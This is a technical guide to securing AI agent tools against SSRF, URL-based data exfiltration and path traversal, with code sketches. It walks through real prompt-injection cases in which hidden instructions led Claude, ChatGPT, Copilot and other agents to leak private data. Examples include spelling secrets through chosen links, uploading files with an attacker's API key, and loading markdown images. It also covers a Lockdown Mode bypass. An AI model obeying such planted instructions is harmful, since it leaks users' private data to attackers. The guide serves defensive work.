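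`is_public` must reject loopback, private, link-local, multicast and other special-purpose addresses in both IPv4 and IPv6. An IPv6 address can contain an IPv4 address, which the code should convert back to IPv4 before checking. IPv6 also has its own private ranges. For example, Google Cloud lists `fd20:ce::254` as the metadata address for machines that use only IPv6. This address is private but not link-local, so a rule that blocked only link-local IPv6 addresses would let it through.

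A permitted name still needs the address check because whoever controls the name also controls where it points. In DNS rebinding, an attacker's name resolves to a public address when the tool checks it, then to an internal address when the client connects. The function prevents this by connecting to the address it checked, without a second lookup. It still uses the original name to verify the site's certificate. Syed also calls for checking the address at connection time rather than when the tool parses the URL.

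HTTPS gives some protection against DNS rebinding, because an internal service is unlikely to hold a valid certificate for the attacker's domain. Without one, the client would end the connection before sending its request. But it would already have contacted the internal machine, and an attacker could infer from the timing that the machine exists.

A redirect is a reply that gives the client a new address to try. Many HTTP clients follow redirects automatically, so checking only the first URL doesn't establish where the request will end up. The function turns off automatic redirects and runs each new address through the whole loop, including the parser and the DNS lookup. The limit of three redirects stops a site from redirecting the tool endlessly.

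The limits on size and time protect the server from huge files and from sites that reply very slowly. These limits should be fixed in code. The URL tool described in Docker's *Fetch Tool* documentation has a default time limit of 30 seconds, but the model can set any limit up to 300 seconds in a call. The tool fixes the maximum response size at 1 MB per URL.

The tool should also send only GET requests and give the model no way to set headers. An internal service might delete a record or restart a program in response to other methods, and a badly designed one may make changes even in response to GET. These two restrictions give the shop a second defense if the address check fails, because the tool cannot request the token that IMDSv2 requires or supply Google's header.

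The last setting, `credentials=None`, stops the tool from sending ambient credentials, such as cookies or access tokens that a client attaches automatically. If it sent them, `fetch_page` would be a confused deputy. The risk is greater for tools that control a real browser. Syed cites a public report of SSRF in an MCP server for Playwright, Microsoft's browser automation software, where the tool may have access to a user's logged-in sessions.

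If a tool needs credentials, it should send them only to the hosts they are for. Docker lets an operator attach fixed headers to every request and removes them when a redirect leads to a different host. The company also recommends an allowlist, because removing headers on redirect doesn't prevent them from being sent if the first request goes to the wrong host.

### A permitted site that redirects inward

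Suppose a customer asks the support agent to read a kettle manual and pastes a link to a manufacturer's website. The website is genuine, but the link opens a page that forwards visitors to any address included in the link. The customer has included the address of the shop's internal stock service.

| Check | First request | After the redirect |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme and port | HTTPS on 443, pass | HTTPS on 443, pass |
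| Host | `manuals.example`, pass | `stock.shop.internal`, pass, because nobody added it to the denylist |
| Address | 203.0.113.20, treated as public, pass | 10.0.0.12, private, refuse |
| Connection | The tool sends a GET request and receives a redirect | The tool never connects |

A tool that checked only the first URL would have followed the redirect and returned the stock service's reply to the model. The customer could then have asked the agent to quote that reply. Blocking `manuals.example` afterward would achieve little, because many other sites redirect visitors the same way and an attacker can set up a new one.

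A host allowlist would have blocked the stock service one step earlier, but it would also have blocked the manufacturer's site unless someone at the shop had listed it.

### Allowlists, denylists and proxies for the open web

An allowlist suits a tool with few destinations. `track_parcel` contacts three couriers, so its list needs three exact hostnames. The tool should still apply the address check as well. Docker's tool has an `allowed_domains` option that rejects any host not on the list before making a network call, and checks every redirect against the same list. An entry such as `example.com` also covers all its subdomains, so the option is looser than an exact match.

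`fetch_page` opens too many different sites for an allowlist. OWASP's advice, as reproduced in *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, is not to rely on a denylist or regular expressions either, because attackers have tools and ready-made lists for bypassing them. An attacker can also get around a denylist of hosts by registering a new domain name and pointing it at a blocked machine.

Docker's `blocked_domains` option compares text without looking up names, so blocking a range of addresses does not block a hostname that resolves to one of them. Docker also warns that the option does not recognize decimal, hexadecimal or octal spellings of an address. An operator who wants to block an address must list each spelling or use a network control.

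Docker's tool covers these gaps by default with a separate check. When it connects directly, it refuses loopback, private and link-local addresses at the moment of connection, which also stops DNS rebinding. An operator can turn this check off with `allow_private_ips` if an agent needs an internal service. The operator can then exclude some internal addresses with `blocked_domains`, as described in Docker's documentation, but only the text comparison protects those addresses. Docker more strongly recommends combining `allow_private_ips` with an allowlist of the internal hosts the agent needs.

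The documentation lists the private IPv4 ranges and the link-local IPv6 range, but it does not specify whether the default check covers private IPv6 addresses such as Google's metadata address. The code may well block more than the listed ranges, so anyone who uses the tool on a machine with IPv6 should test whether it blocks these addresses.

The rule "public addresses only" is the best basis for a tool that must read the open web. It resembles a denylist, but it blocks known ranges of IP addresses instead of an endless supply of names. It doesn't protect services that have a public address but accept requests only from the shop's servers. For example, a supplier might let the shop's server into its price system without a password, and `fetch_page` could then reach that system because the request would come from an approved address. Sending the tool's traffic from a different public address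 that no partner has approved prevents this.

An outbound proxy is a separate program that makes requests on the tool's behalf. The NSA recommends a filtering proxy, such as the open-source programs Squid and tinyproxy, that permits specific URLs and access methods. A proxy covers requests that developers forgot to check, like OpenClaw's video downloads, as long as a firewall blocks all direct connections. Otherwise, code that ignores the proxy setting also bypasses the filter.

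When a request uses HTTPS, an ordinary proxy can read the host and port but not the full URL or the method, so it can't filter by either of those. Enforcing the NSA's rule for these requests requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, which exposes everything the tool sends and receives to the proxy. For `fetch_page`, filtering by host and address is enough to prevent SSRF.

Adding a proxy can also disable the tool's address check. The proxy usually looks up the hostname itself, so the tool connects to the proxy's address and its check doesn't cover the final one. Docker documents this problem with its own desktop software, which can send some requests through a proxy. The check at the moment of connection doesn't cover those requests, so Docker restricts this route to hostnames it owns. If the shop uses a proxy, the proxy must refuse internal addresses and connect to the address it has checked.

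The shop runs `fetch_page` on a separate machine with no cloud credentials and no route to the internal network. The tool's code applies the full check, and its traffic leaves through a proxy that repeats the address check. Even an attacker who got past both checks could not reach an internal service. The tool can still contact any public site, including one an attacker set up to collect private data sent in URLs.

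## Stopping private data from leaving inside a URL

The address check in `fetch_page` approves any public website, including one that an attacker owns. Although the tool only reads pages, requesting one from the attacker's site sends the attacker data, because the request must specify which page to return.

### Why reading a page also sends data

When an agent requests a URL, the site receives the path and any parameters and commonly logs them. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that instructions on a web page can cause the model to request a URL on an attacker's site with private text, such as an email address or a document title, added to the end. The attacker then reads the text in the site's log. The user may not notice, because an app can make the request in the background while loading an image or previewing a link.

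The protections from the previous section don't stop private data from leaving inside a URL. HTTPS encrypts the request on its way to the site, but here the site belongs to the attacker. The 1 MB limit in `fetch_page` applies only to the reply, and although the tool bans methods other than GET, a GET request can still carry data in its URL.

An allowlist of reputable sites helps, but an attacker can get around it with a redirect if the tool checks only the first address. OpenAI also says that a strict list causes frequent false alarms, which can lead people to click through warnings.

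A reputable site can also leak data without a redirect. In 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger used such sites to extract a user's chat history from ChatGPT. According to *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, on his blog Embrace The Red, the attacker needs a site that ChatGPT treats as safe, a way to send it data with a GET request, and a way to see what it received. A public service that shows its users a log of incoming requests meets the last two conditions, and Google's Antigravity had such a service on its default allowlist.

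### Rules about where a URL came from

A host can check whether the model could have put private data into the URL, rather than judging the destination. If the exact URL existed before the model needed it, the model cannot have written a customer's phone number into it. This is a provenance rule, meaning that it depends on where the URL came from. The host has to enforce it because an MCP server cannot tell a string's origin.

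Anthropic applies such a rule in `web_fetch`, the tool its Claude models use to open web pages. According to its developer documentation for the Claude 4.6 models, the tool can fetch a URL only if the URL has already appeared in the conversation, whether in a user's message, in the result of a tool that the developer runs, or in an earlier search or fetch result. The tool refuses URLs that Claude makes up or that come from Anthropic's code-running tools. If it accepted URLs from those tools, a model could have a program assemble a URL and print it, which would make the URL look like a result.

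Anthropic warns of "residual risk" and recommends the tool only for trusted environments or data that isn't sensitive. Developers who worry about exfiltration can turn it off, limit it to certain domains or cap the number of fetches, which is unlimited by default.

Willison found a weakness in the rule when the tool came out in September 2025. Many applications paste untrusted text, such as an email or a support ticket, into the user message they send to the model. Any URL in that text counts as one the user supplied. He still considered the ban on invented URLs valuable, because the usual attack tells the model to construct one.

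In January 2026, OpenAI described a design that checks whether a URL is already public before an agent loads it automatically. The system looks for the exact URL in an index built by a crawler, a program that finds pages by following links. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the URL is in the index, someone published it independently of the conversation, so it is much less likely to contain the user's data. If not, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

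OpenAI's index closes one gap in Anthropic's rule. If an attacker puts a new URL in an email and the email reaches the conversation, the URL will still fail OpenAI's check unless the crawler has found it elsewhere. However, the index also lacks many harmless URLs, such as a courier's page for one parcel, which should not be in any public index.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls the mechanism Safe Url and says the warning can show the user the information that would be sent. OpenAI uses it for searches and page visits in Deep Research, its research agent, and for page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser. In most of the attacks OpenAI knows of, the model refuses because of its training, before Safe Url is needed. But one attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked in half of their tests, which is a good reason to have a check that doesn't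 depend on the model.

The warning works only if the user heeds it. Willison reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers of its programming agent each received one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused. Responding to a warning about a link is a different task, but a designer should not count on a much better result.

OpenAI claims only to address quiet leaks through the URL itself. The check does not establish that a page is truthful or free of hostile instructions. Rehberger, who reported the URL problem to OpenAI in 2023, welcomed the company's technical paper on the design as a significant improvement. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he also describes a way around the check, which the technical paper acknowledges. An attacker who owns a large blog probably already has 36 pages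 in the index. The attacker can assign each page a letter or digit, then use hostile instructions to make the model spell out a secret by visiting the matching pages in order. With thousands of pages, the attacker could assign whole words.

Rehberger suggests that the agent should never visit the same URL twice in a session, or should reuse a stored copy so the second request never reaches the site. He doubts that every product team will adopt the check. An earlier version of OpenAI's protection was missing from the macOS and iOS apps.

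### Spelling a name with links

In July 2026 a similar trick worked against the Claude chat app. *The Memory Heist* (2026) describes how the developer Ayush Paul got the app to reveal facts about him to a website he controlled. The app adds a summary of a user's past conversations to every new one, so Claude had private data from the start of the conversation.

Paul first asked Claude to open an address on his site that ended in his name. `web_fetch` refused because Claude had composed the address. But the tool did accept links from pages it had already fetched, so Paul built a home page with a link for each letter. Each link led to a page with the same set of letters to choose from, which his server generated on demand. When he asked Claude to spell his name, his log recorded ten requests, each for an address one character longer than the last.

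Every URL followed the rule because Claude had copied it from a page. But Claude chose which links to use, and its choices spelled out the name.

A real attack required Claude to do this without the user asking. Simple hostile instructions worked unreliably, and Claude was suspicious of an invented loyalty program. Paul then disguised the site as a coffee shop behind a security check from Cloudflare, which protects many websites from abusive traffic. He claimed on the page that AI assistants had to identify themselves by finding their user's name in an alphabetical directory. According to Willison's *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (2026), the site showed this page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the link would not have seen it. The attack revealed Paul's name, home city and employer.

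Willison reports that Anthropic has since stopped `web_fetch` from following links in the pages it fetches. Anthropic did not pay Paul a bounty, telling him its staff had already found the problem. The fix makes research slower because Claude can no longer open a site's front page and follow a link to the right article. Developers who use the tool through Anthropic's API should test which version of the rule applies to them because, according to the documentation for the Claude 4.6 models, the tool can still follow links from earlier fetches.

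ChatGPT had the same weakness in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that OpenAI had made ChatGPT open URLs only exactly as provided. Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company Radware, then wrote an email containing ready-made links for every character, with a numbered link for each position the character could take. When the user later asked ChatGPT for help with Gmail, ChatGPT read the email and opened the links in the order that spelled out private data. The numbers let the attacker restore that order if requests arrived out of sequence. Babo reported the attack in September, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December.

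Numbered links also make Rehberger's ban on repeat visits less effective, because the model never has to visit the same URL twice. Ten positions with 27 possible characters each (the alphabet and a hyphen) require only 270 pages, so an attacker could publish them all and wait for a crawler to find them. Paul's original design would fail OpenAI's check because it needs a separate page for every possible beginning of a name, and there are about 206 trillion ten-character strings of these characters.

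### How much a choice of links can carry

It is possible to calculate the most that an agent can reveal this way. Suppose a page has N links and the model follows one of them. The site's owner can then distinguish N cases. If the next page again has N links, there are N × N possible sequences, and after k choices there are N^k. One bit distinguishes two cases, so the number of bits in the whole sequence is at most:

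```text
log2(N^k) = k × log2(N)
```

If the model can choose among 26 links, each fetch can leak at most log2(26), or about 4.70 bits. Five fetches can leak at most 23.5 bits, enough to distinguish 11,881,376 sequences. That is sufficient for a five-letter surname or a six-digit order number, but not for a ten-digit phone number, which takes 33.2 bits. Twelve fetches can leak at most 56.4 bits, enough for a 16-digit card number (53.2 bits) if the model converts the digits into letters correctly.

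The formula counts only fetches in which the model chooses a link. Loading the attacker's home page uses one fetch and reveals no letters, so a limit of five would have stopped Paul's demonstration at "ayus". If the model may stop early, the stopping point also carries information, but with 26 links it adds less than a tenth of a bit. A model that can delay its requests could also signal through the delays, which the formula doesn't cover.

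The attacker decides how many links a page has:

| Links to choose from | Most that 5 fetches can carry | Most that 12 fetches can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 5 bits | 12 bits |
| 26 | 23.5 bits | 56.4 bits |
| 1,000 | 49.8 bits | 119.6 bits |
| 25,000 | 73.0 bits | 175.3 bits |

The last row assumes links of 40 characters each, about 25,000 of which fit into the 1 MB that `fetch_page` accepts. Capacity grows with the logarithm of N, so going from 26 links to 25,000 only triples it. But capacity grows in direct proportion to the number of fetches, so a cap on fetches is a more dependable limit than a cap on links. The cap has to cover the whole conversation. The `max_uses` setting in Anthropic's tool counts fetches per API request, and a chat application normally sends a new request for each of the user's messages. An attacker who gets five fetches per message can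 therefore collect a long secret over an afternoon's conversation.

Rehberger's ban on repeat visits lowers the bound only slightly. With 26 fixed pages and no repeats, five visits can carry 22.9 bits and twelve can carry 52.0. In practice the ban helps more than that, because the model can no longer spell a word that repeats a letter and would need a more complicated code.

A provenance rule, which lets the agent fetch only URLs already in its context, limits leaks far more than a cap on the number of fetches. Anthropic limits URLs to 250 characters. If a model could fill 200 of them freely, choosing each from 64 characters, a single request would carry 1,200 bits. Under the rule, an agent choosing among 26 links would need 256 requests to send as much. Without the rule, a cap of five fetches would still let out several paragraphs of text. With the rule but no cap, the agent can leak a name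 in ten requests and a longer text if it keeps going.

Anthropic's fix corresponds to the first row of the table. If the user has pasted one link to the attacker's site and the tool will not follow any others there, the model has no choice of links, so the attacker learns at most one bit, whether the agent opened the page. Search results still give the model a choice of pages, and an attacker with one indexed page per letter could presumably receive one letter with each search and fetch.

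Even a single leaked bit can matter if the attacker chooses what it reveals, such as whether a company has accepted a takeover offer. A host that handles such secrets needs to prevent the request altogether.

### Permitted domains and overlooked routes

Besides the tool that opens web pages, an agent may have other ways to contact outside servers. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, limits outgoing traffic to a list of domains. Anthropic's API domain was on the list when the security company PromptArmor tested the agent in January 2026. Willison explains that PromptArmor's hostile instructions included an API key from the attacker's own Anthropic account. The agent used the key to upload the user's files to that account, where the attacker could collect them.

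The allowlist worked as designed. It checked which company would receive the files, but that company stores files for millions of customers, and the key determined which customer received them.

In March another security company, Oasis, found the same route out of the sandbox where the Claude chat app runs code. TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* explains that the only outside server the sandbox could reach was Anthropic's API. The researchers hid instructions in a link that opened a new chat with a prefilled message. Claude then searched the victim's past conversations and uploaded what it found to the attacker's account.

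One remedy is a proxy that adds the user's own key to each request and rejects any other key. That would have stopped both uploads, but not a test that the security company Darktrace published in November. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) reports that Darktrace's researchers assumed an attacker had already broken into a developer's computer and stolen the developer's own Claude credentials. The researchers then had Claude Code upload a 1 GB file through Anthropic's API in three pieces. All the traffic went to the domain the agent normally contacts. Darktrace does not call this a vulnerability in the platform and has not seen criminals use it.

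A stricter proxy could allow only requests to the model and refuse those to file storage, which would have blocked the upload in all three cases. It would have to decrypt the traffic to tell the two kinds of request apart, and it would also disable file uploads for users who need them.

A tool may send network requests even if its name doesn't suggest it. Notion's search tool, for example, accepted URLs, and in a September 2025 attack that used it, hidden text in a PDF presented the attacker's address as part of an internal system. A reviewer could have found the problem by checking every tool, not only those with "fetch" in their names, for network requests to an address taken from the tool's argument.

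The agent's reply can also send data without any tool call. Many chat apps accept Markdown, a notation for formatting text, and let the model include an image by giving its URL. The user's browser requests the image as soon as the reply appears. If the URL ends in private data, the server that hosts the image receives that data and can still return a real picture. Apps often prevent this with a content security policy that lists the domains from which the browser may load images.

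Such lists go out of date. In the Salesforce case, the hostile text in the contact form contained a request for an image from a domain that Salesforce still trusted but no longer owned. The researchers registered the domain and received the email addresses. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Willison also describes, researchers at Aim Labs found a page on a trusted Microsoft Teams domain that would forward a request to any other address. Copilot also filtered links and images, but the filters missed a less common Markdown syntax for both.

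Sometimes the request comes from a program that the agent's developers did not write. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch a preview of each link in a message. PromptArmor warns that an agent posting in such an app can therefore leak data without anyone clicking the link, and that OpenClaw was exposed by default when people used it through Telegram. Willison (2024) notes that developers can turn off previews for the messages an app sends in Slack. PromptArmor also found that OpenAI's log viewer, where developers review their applications' conversations, loaded images even if the application had blocked them.

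Looking up a hostname can also send data to an attacker. The DNS query usually has to reach the server responsible for the domain, which may be the attacker's. Private text in the first part of the hostname arrives there even if the computer never connects to the site. Check Point, another security company, used DNS queries to get data out of ChatGPT, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations*. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026. `fetch_page` looks up the hostname before deciding whether the address is public, so the hostname has already been sent by the time the tool refuses the URL. A provenance check can prevent this leak only if it runs before the lookup.

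### Lockdown Mode and what it costs

Because data can leave by so many routes, a user who handles very sensitive data may prefer to block outgoing requests in general. OpenAI offers this as an optional setting called Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced it in February for organizations, mainly for executives and security teams, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June.

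In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An attacker's site therefore can't log a visit, whichever link the model chooses.

This protection restricts several ChatGPT features. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, warns that search results may be stale or missing. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies and cannot download files for analysis, though it can work on files the user uploads. Deep Research and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out longer tasks on its own, do not work. Users can turn the setting off for a single chat, which makes it less inconvenient but also lets someone in a hurry remove the protection just when a task involves the open web.

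In organizations, data could still leave through connected apps, because Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable all of them. An administrator must choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against any action that writes data where an outsider might see it. It considers reading from a trusted app less risky, although the app can still supply private data that an attacker wants to send elsewhere. Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

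Willison approves of Lockdown Mode because it uses fixed rules to close the route by which data could leave, rather than relying on an AI system that an attacker could trick. He also infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker. Even in this mode, hostile instructions can reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and distort its answer, and OpenAI expects that unforeseen combinations of features may leak data.

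Check Point found a bypass of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) places the flaw in the desktop app's HTML preview, which could open a pop-up window outside its sandbox. The window could then send the chat to an attacker's server without any action by the user. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported it in November. Lockdown Mode's restriction on browsing still worked, but the setting did not block network access from the preview, which was a separate part of the app.

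### The rule for the shop's agent

The shop already blocks `fetch_page` once a conversation has accessed order data or an attachment. What remained at risk was anything the customer had typed herself, such as her address. A provenance rule in the host removes most of that risk. This sketch uses invented names:

```python
def may_fetch(url, chat):
    known = chat.urls_typed_by_customer | manual_urls
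    return (url in known
            and chat.fetch_count < 5
            and not chat.has_read_private_data)
```

The host collects URLs from the customer's own text before adding anything else to the message, which avoids the weakness that Willison found. `manual_urls` is a list of product manuals that the shop maintains and gives to the model. Links on fetched pages never enter either set. The comparison requires an exact match, so the model cannot add a parameter to a permitted address.

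`fetch_page` may still follow redirects after its address check. The site sets the redirect's destination and has only the data that the request already sent, so the model cannot use a redirect to send out any more.

If a customer pastes one link, an attacker who controls the page learns only that the agent opened it. If she pastes five links to the same site, the order in which the agent opens them can reveal a few more bits. The limit of five fetches keeps this leak small.

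The shop's chat window also has to block images in the agent's replies and make a link clickable only if its address is in `known`. The same rules apply to the page where support staff read old conversations, since a reply that was harmless in the customer's window could otherwise load an image there.

Customers will notice the restriction when they ask the agent to look something up on a manufacturer's website without giving a link. If the page is not on the shop's list, the agent has to ask them to paste the address.

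## Restricting which files a path can reach

In path traversal, an attacker uses a path to reach a file outside the directory that the tool should serve. Checking only the path's text may not prevent this, because the operating system resolves the path in steps, much as a URL goes through a parser, a DNS lookup and sometimes redirects. The tool may therefore approve one file and open another.

The shop replaced the path in `read_attachment` with a server-issued reference, but many other tools, especially those used by coding agents, need real paths. To see what such a tool must check, suppose the shop had kept `read_attachment(path)` and stored customers' uploads in `/srv/agent/data`.

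### How a path leads to a file

In a file path, `..` means the parent directory, so a path that starts in the uploads directory can lead outside it. Putting the directory's name in front of the model's path doesn't prevent this. TutorialEdge's *MCP Server Security in Go* gives the example of a tool that joins the two with Go's standard function, which resolves each `..` and can return a path to anywhere on the disk.

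An absolute path starts at the top of the file system. On Windows, it can also start with a drive letter or the name of a network share. In Python, joining an absolute path to a directory silently discards the directory, according to *path_security*, a Model Context Protocol page that documents a path-checking module in the protocol's official Python development kit.

A symbolic link is a small file that contains another path, which the operating system follows automatically. The path `/srv/agent/data/photo.jpg` could be a link to the server's password file, and the text of the path wouldn't show it. A hard link is a second name for an existing file. It is harder to detect because it has no target to look up, but it must be on the same file system as the file it names. Keeping uploads on a separate file system therefore prevents hard links to system files.

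Encodings can hide part of a path. In a URL, `%2F` stands for a slash, so a tool that checks a path and then decodes it may open a path with more components than it checked. The tool should decode once, before the check. It should also refuse null bytes, which many operating system functions treat as the end of the path. A check that reads past the null byte might approve a path because of a file extension that the system ignores.

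Macs and Windows computers usually ignore letter case in file names, but most programming languages don't when they compare strings. Canyon Road's *A Year of AI Tool Exploits, One Root Cause* describes how this affected Cursor, a programming environment with a built-in agent. Cursor asked the user for confirmation before changing certain settings files, but it compared paths case-sensitively, so the agent could change the same file without confirmation by capitalizing the path differently. Such mismatches are most dangerous in a denylist, because a missed spelling gives access to a forbidden file, while in an allowlist it only blocks a legitimate one.

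Some paths don't lead to ordinary files. Linux presents devices and running processes as files. One of these files holds a process's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords. Opening a named pipe, which programs use to pass data to each other, can leave the tool waiting forever. Windows reserves names such as `CON` and `COM1` for devices, and one file server listed on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, has code to reject them. A directory inside the permitted one may also be a mounted disk or network share, so a path that stays within the permitted directory can still reach data stored elsewhere.

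The text of a path alone does not show which file it leads to, so a tool has to find out. GitLab's *CVE-2025-67364* (2026) describes a server, fast-filesystem-mcp, that tried to do this with the JavaScript function `path.resolve()`. The function only rearranges text and does not look for links on the disk, so a link inside the permitted directory passed the check even though it led to a file outside. Tenable's *CVE-2025-67366* describes almost the same flaw in another file server, which checked the path before resolving links and then read the file with a function that followed them.

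### The prefix mistake

Even a fully resolved path needs the right comparison. Suppose the tool may read `/srv/agent/data`, and the shop keeps staff files next to it in `/srv/agent/data-private`. Many tools test whether the resolved path starts with the text of the permitted directory:

| File after resolving | Text starts with `/srv/agent/data` | First three components match | Correct decision |
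|---|---|---|---|
| `/srv/agent/data/1182/photo.jpg` | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| `/srv/agent/data-private/staff.csv` | Yes | No | Refuse |
| `/srv/agent/config.txt` | No | No | Refuse |

The second file passes the text comparison because `data-private` begins with `data`. Comparing the paths component by component rejects the file because the two names are different.

Adding a slash to the end of the permitted directory before comparing also works, as long as the code handles the directory itself separately. The repaired reference Filesystem server uses this method. The discussion of a pull request by the developer Christian-Sidak shows that the method can fail on Windows, where a network share's name may already end in a separator. The code then adds a second one, and legitimate paths no longer match. A library function that compares paths component by component avoids the problem.

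Published advice for MCP developers still recommends the flawed comparison. In *5 MCP Server Security Mistakes That Could Expose Your AI Stack*, Whoff (an AI agent, according to the article) labels one version of a file tool "Better" because it resolves the path, including symbolic links. But that version then compares the two paths as text with `startswith`, so it would still serve `data-private`. The sample code in *MCP Server Security Best Practices* makes the same comparison and also fails to resolve symbolic links, because it uses `path.resolve()`.

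A sample server from MCP Playground also compares prefixes, but it first refuses absolute paths and any path that contains two dots in a row. A request needs one of those to reach a neighboring directory, so this first check happens to block any neighboring directory that the prefix comparison would allow. It also refuses harmless names such as `1.0..2.0`, and it doesn't stop links that lead outside the allowed directory.

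*MCP-FS-01*, a rule in the community MCP Security Standard, warns against naive prefix validation but claims that resolving the path prevents such bypasses. Resolving does stop bypasses that use `..` or symbolic links, but `/srv/agent/data-private/staff.csv` is already fully resolved and still passes a prefix check for `/srv/agent/data`.

### The Filesystem server and Claude Code

Anthropic made the prefix mistake in its own Filesystem server, meant as a reference for other developers. An operator lists the permitted directories at startup, and the server should refuse access to everything else. *EscapeRoute*, Beber's report for the security company Cymulate, describes two ways around this restriction. In the first, Beber asked Claude which directories were permitted, then had it list a neighboring directory whose name began with the name of a permitted one. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025)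 attributes the flaw to a "colliding path prefix".

Claude also noticed the problem, but only after it had obtained the files. It compared the directory it had just read with the server's list and commented that this might be a security vulnerability.

The second flaw, CVE-2025-53109, involved symbolic links. The server resolved links and raised an error if the target lay outside the permitted directories, but the surrounding code treated every error as a sign that the file did not exist yet. It then checked the parent directory instead, which makes sense for a new file, and the link's parent directory was permitted. The server therefore approved the original path, and the operating system followed the link to the forbidden file.

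The attack needs a link in a directory the server accepts. In Beber's test, another user of the same computer created the link. Claude ran with higher privileges than that user, so it could read `/etc/sudoers`, the file that determines who may run commands as administrator. A link can also arrive in a code repository the victim downloads.

Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged them on 1 May and released a fix on 1 July. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* notes that Rehberger found the prefix flaw independently, and that the fix came with a rewrite of large parts of the server. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists versions before 0.6.3 as affected, while OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) puts the cutoff at 0.6.4. Both recommend version 2025.7.1, so operators should install that or a later version.

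Claude Code also had the prefix flaw. It should have opened files only in the directory where the user started it, but it would also open files in a neighboring directory whose name began with the same text. If started in `shop`, for example, it would also open files in `shop-old`. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), an attacker needed such a neighboring directory to exist, or the ability to create one, and also had to get untrusted text into Claude Code's context. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) lists versions below 0.2.111 as affected, and automatic updates delivered the fix.

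Known kinds of attack were enough to exploit all of these flaws. Rehberger, who once worked on file systems at Microsoft, observes that MCP servers often have "classic" vulnerabilities that have become rare elsewhere. The reference Git server is another example. According to *fsguard mcp*, its option to stay within one repository did not verify the path.

### Checking and opening the file

The following sketch applies the checks in order. As in `fetch_page`, `require` stops the call if its condition is false, and several helper names are invented.

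```python
ROOT = Path("/srv/agent/data").resolve(strict=True)
ROOT_HANDLE = open_directory(ROOT)

def read_file(requested):
    require("\0" not in requested)
    require(not is_absolute_path(requested))
    target = (ROOT / requested).resolve(strict=True)
    require(target.is_relative_to(ROOT))
    relative = target.relative_to(ROOT)
    require(not is_forbidden(relative))
    file = open_beneath(ROOT_HANDLE, relative, mode="read",
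                        follow_links=False, wait=False)
    require(is_regular_file(file))
    return read(file, max_bytes=1_000_000)
```

The first step is to choose a root directory, because every later check depends on it. This directory should hold only files that the tool may serve. A home directory is a poor choice because it usually contains passwords and keys. The operator should set the root in the server's configuration, where the model can't change it.

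The Roots feature of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), deprecated in the July 2026 specification, lets a client tell a server which directories matter for a task. MCP describes these directories as guidance, not access control. Developers should now pass directories through tool parameters, resource addresses or the server's configuration. Only the configuration is suitable for a security limit, because the model could name a broader directory in a parameter.

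The function then resolves the whole path, including links, and compares the result with the root component by component. Python's `is_relative_to` makes that comparison, but only on the text it receives, so the path must be resolved first. If the file doesn't exist, `resolve` raises an error. As with URLs, the model should get the same short message for this error as for a refusal, so that an attacker can't learn which files exist outside the root. The old Filesystem server's error message listed all the permitted directories, which an attacker needs to look for a neighboring directory with a similar name.

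The tool also has to end the call when a path fails the check. Snyk, a security company, describes how a documentation server for the AI framework Mastra detected path traversal and logged an error, but then continued with the call.

Another program may replace a file with a link after the server checks the path but before it opens the file. *Security Report* (2026) describes this gap in a community file server, where all 14 tools checked the path's text and opened the file in a separate step. An attacker could submit a legitimate file's path, then replace the file with a link between the two steps. This requires write access to the directory and good timing. The risk is small if only the upload service can write there, but much greater in a project folder that the agent's other tools can change.

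The sketch closes the gap by opening the file relative to `ROOT_HANDLE`, a reference to the root directory that the server obtained at startup. On Linux, the system call `openat2` can refuse any path that leaves that directory or passes through a link. Legitimate links inside the root still work because the function has already replaced them with their targets. If someone swaps in a new link after the check, the call fails. Go has offered similar protection through `os.Root` since version 1.24, but `os.Root` follows links that stay inside the root.

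The `safe_join` function in MCP's Python kit resolves and compares paths but does not open the file. For directories that other programs may change, Model Context Protocol suggests adding the `O_NOFOLLOW` option or using the platform's own confinement features. Platform confinement is safer because `O_NOFOLLOW` refuses a link only in the last component of the path, so it would miss a link that had replaced a directory earlier in the path.

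After opening the file, the function checks that it is an ordinary file. `wait=False` keeps a named pipe from blocking the tool before this check, and the size limit keeps the tool from reading endlessly from a device. Neither measure detects a disk mounted inside the root, but `openat2` has an option that blocks paths that cross into one.

The sketch opens every file for reading only. An agent that also needs to write should have a separate tool with its own, smaller root directory. The operating system can also enforce this separation. In the sample configuration that Playbooks' *Filesystem MCP Server* reproduces, the server runs in a Docker container with one of its directories mounted read-only, so an error in the server's path check would not let the model change anything in that directory.

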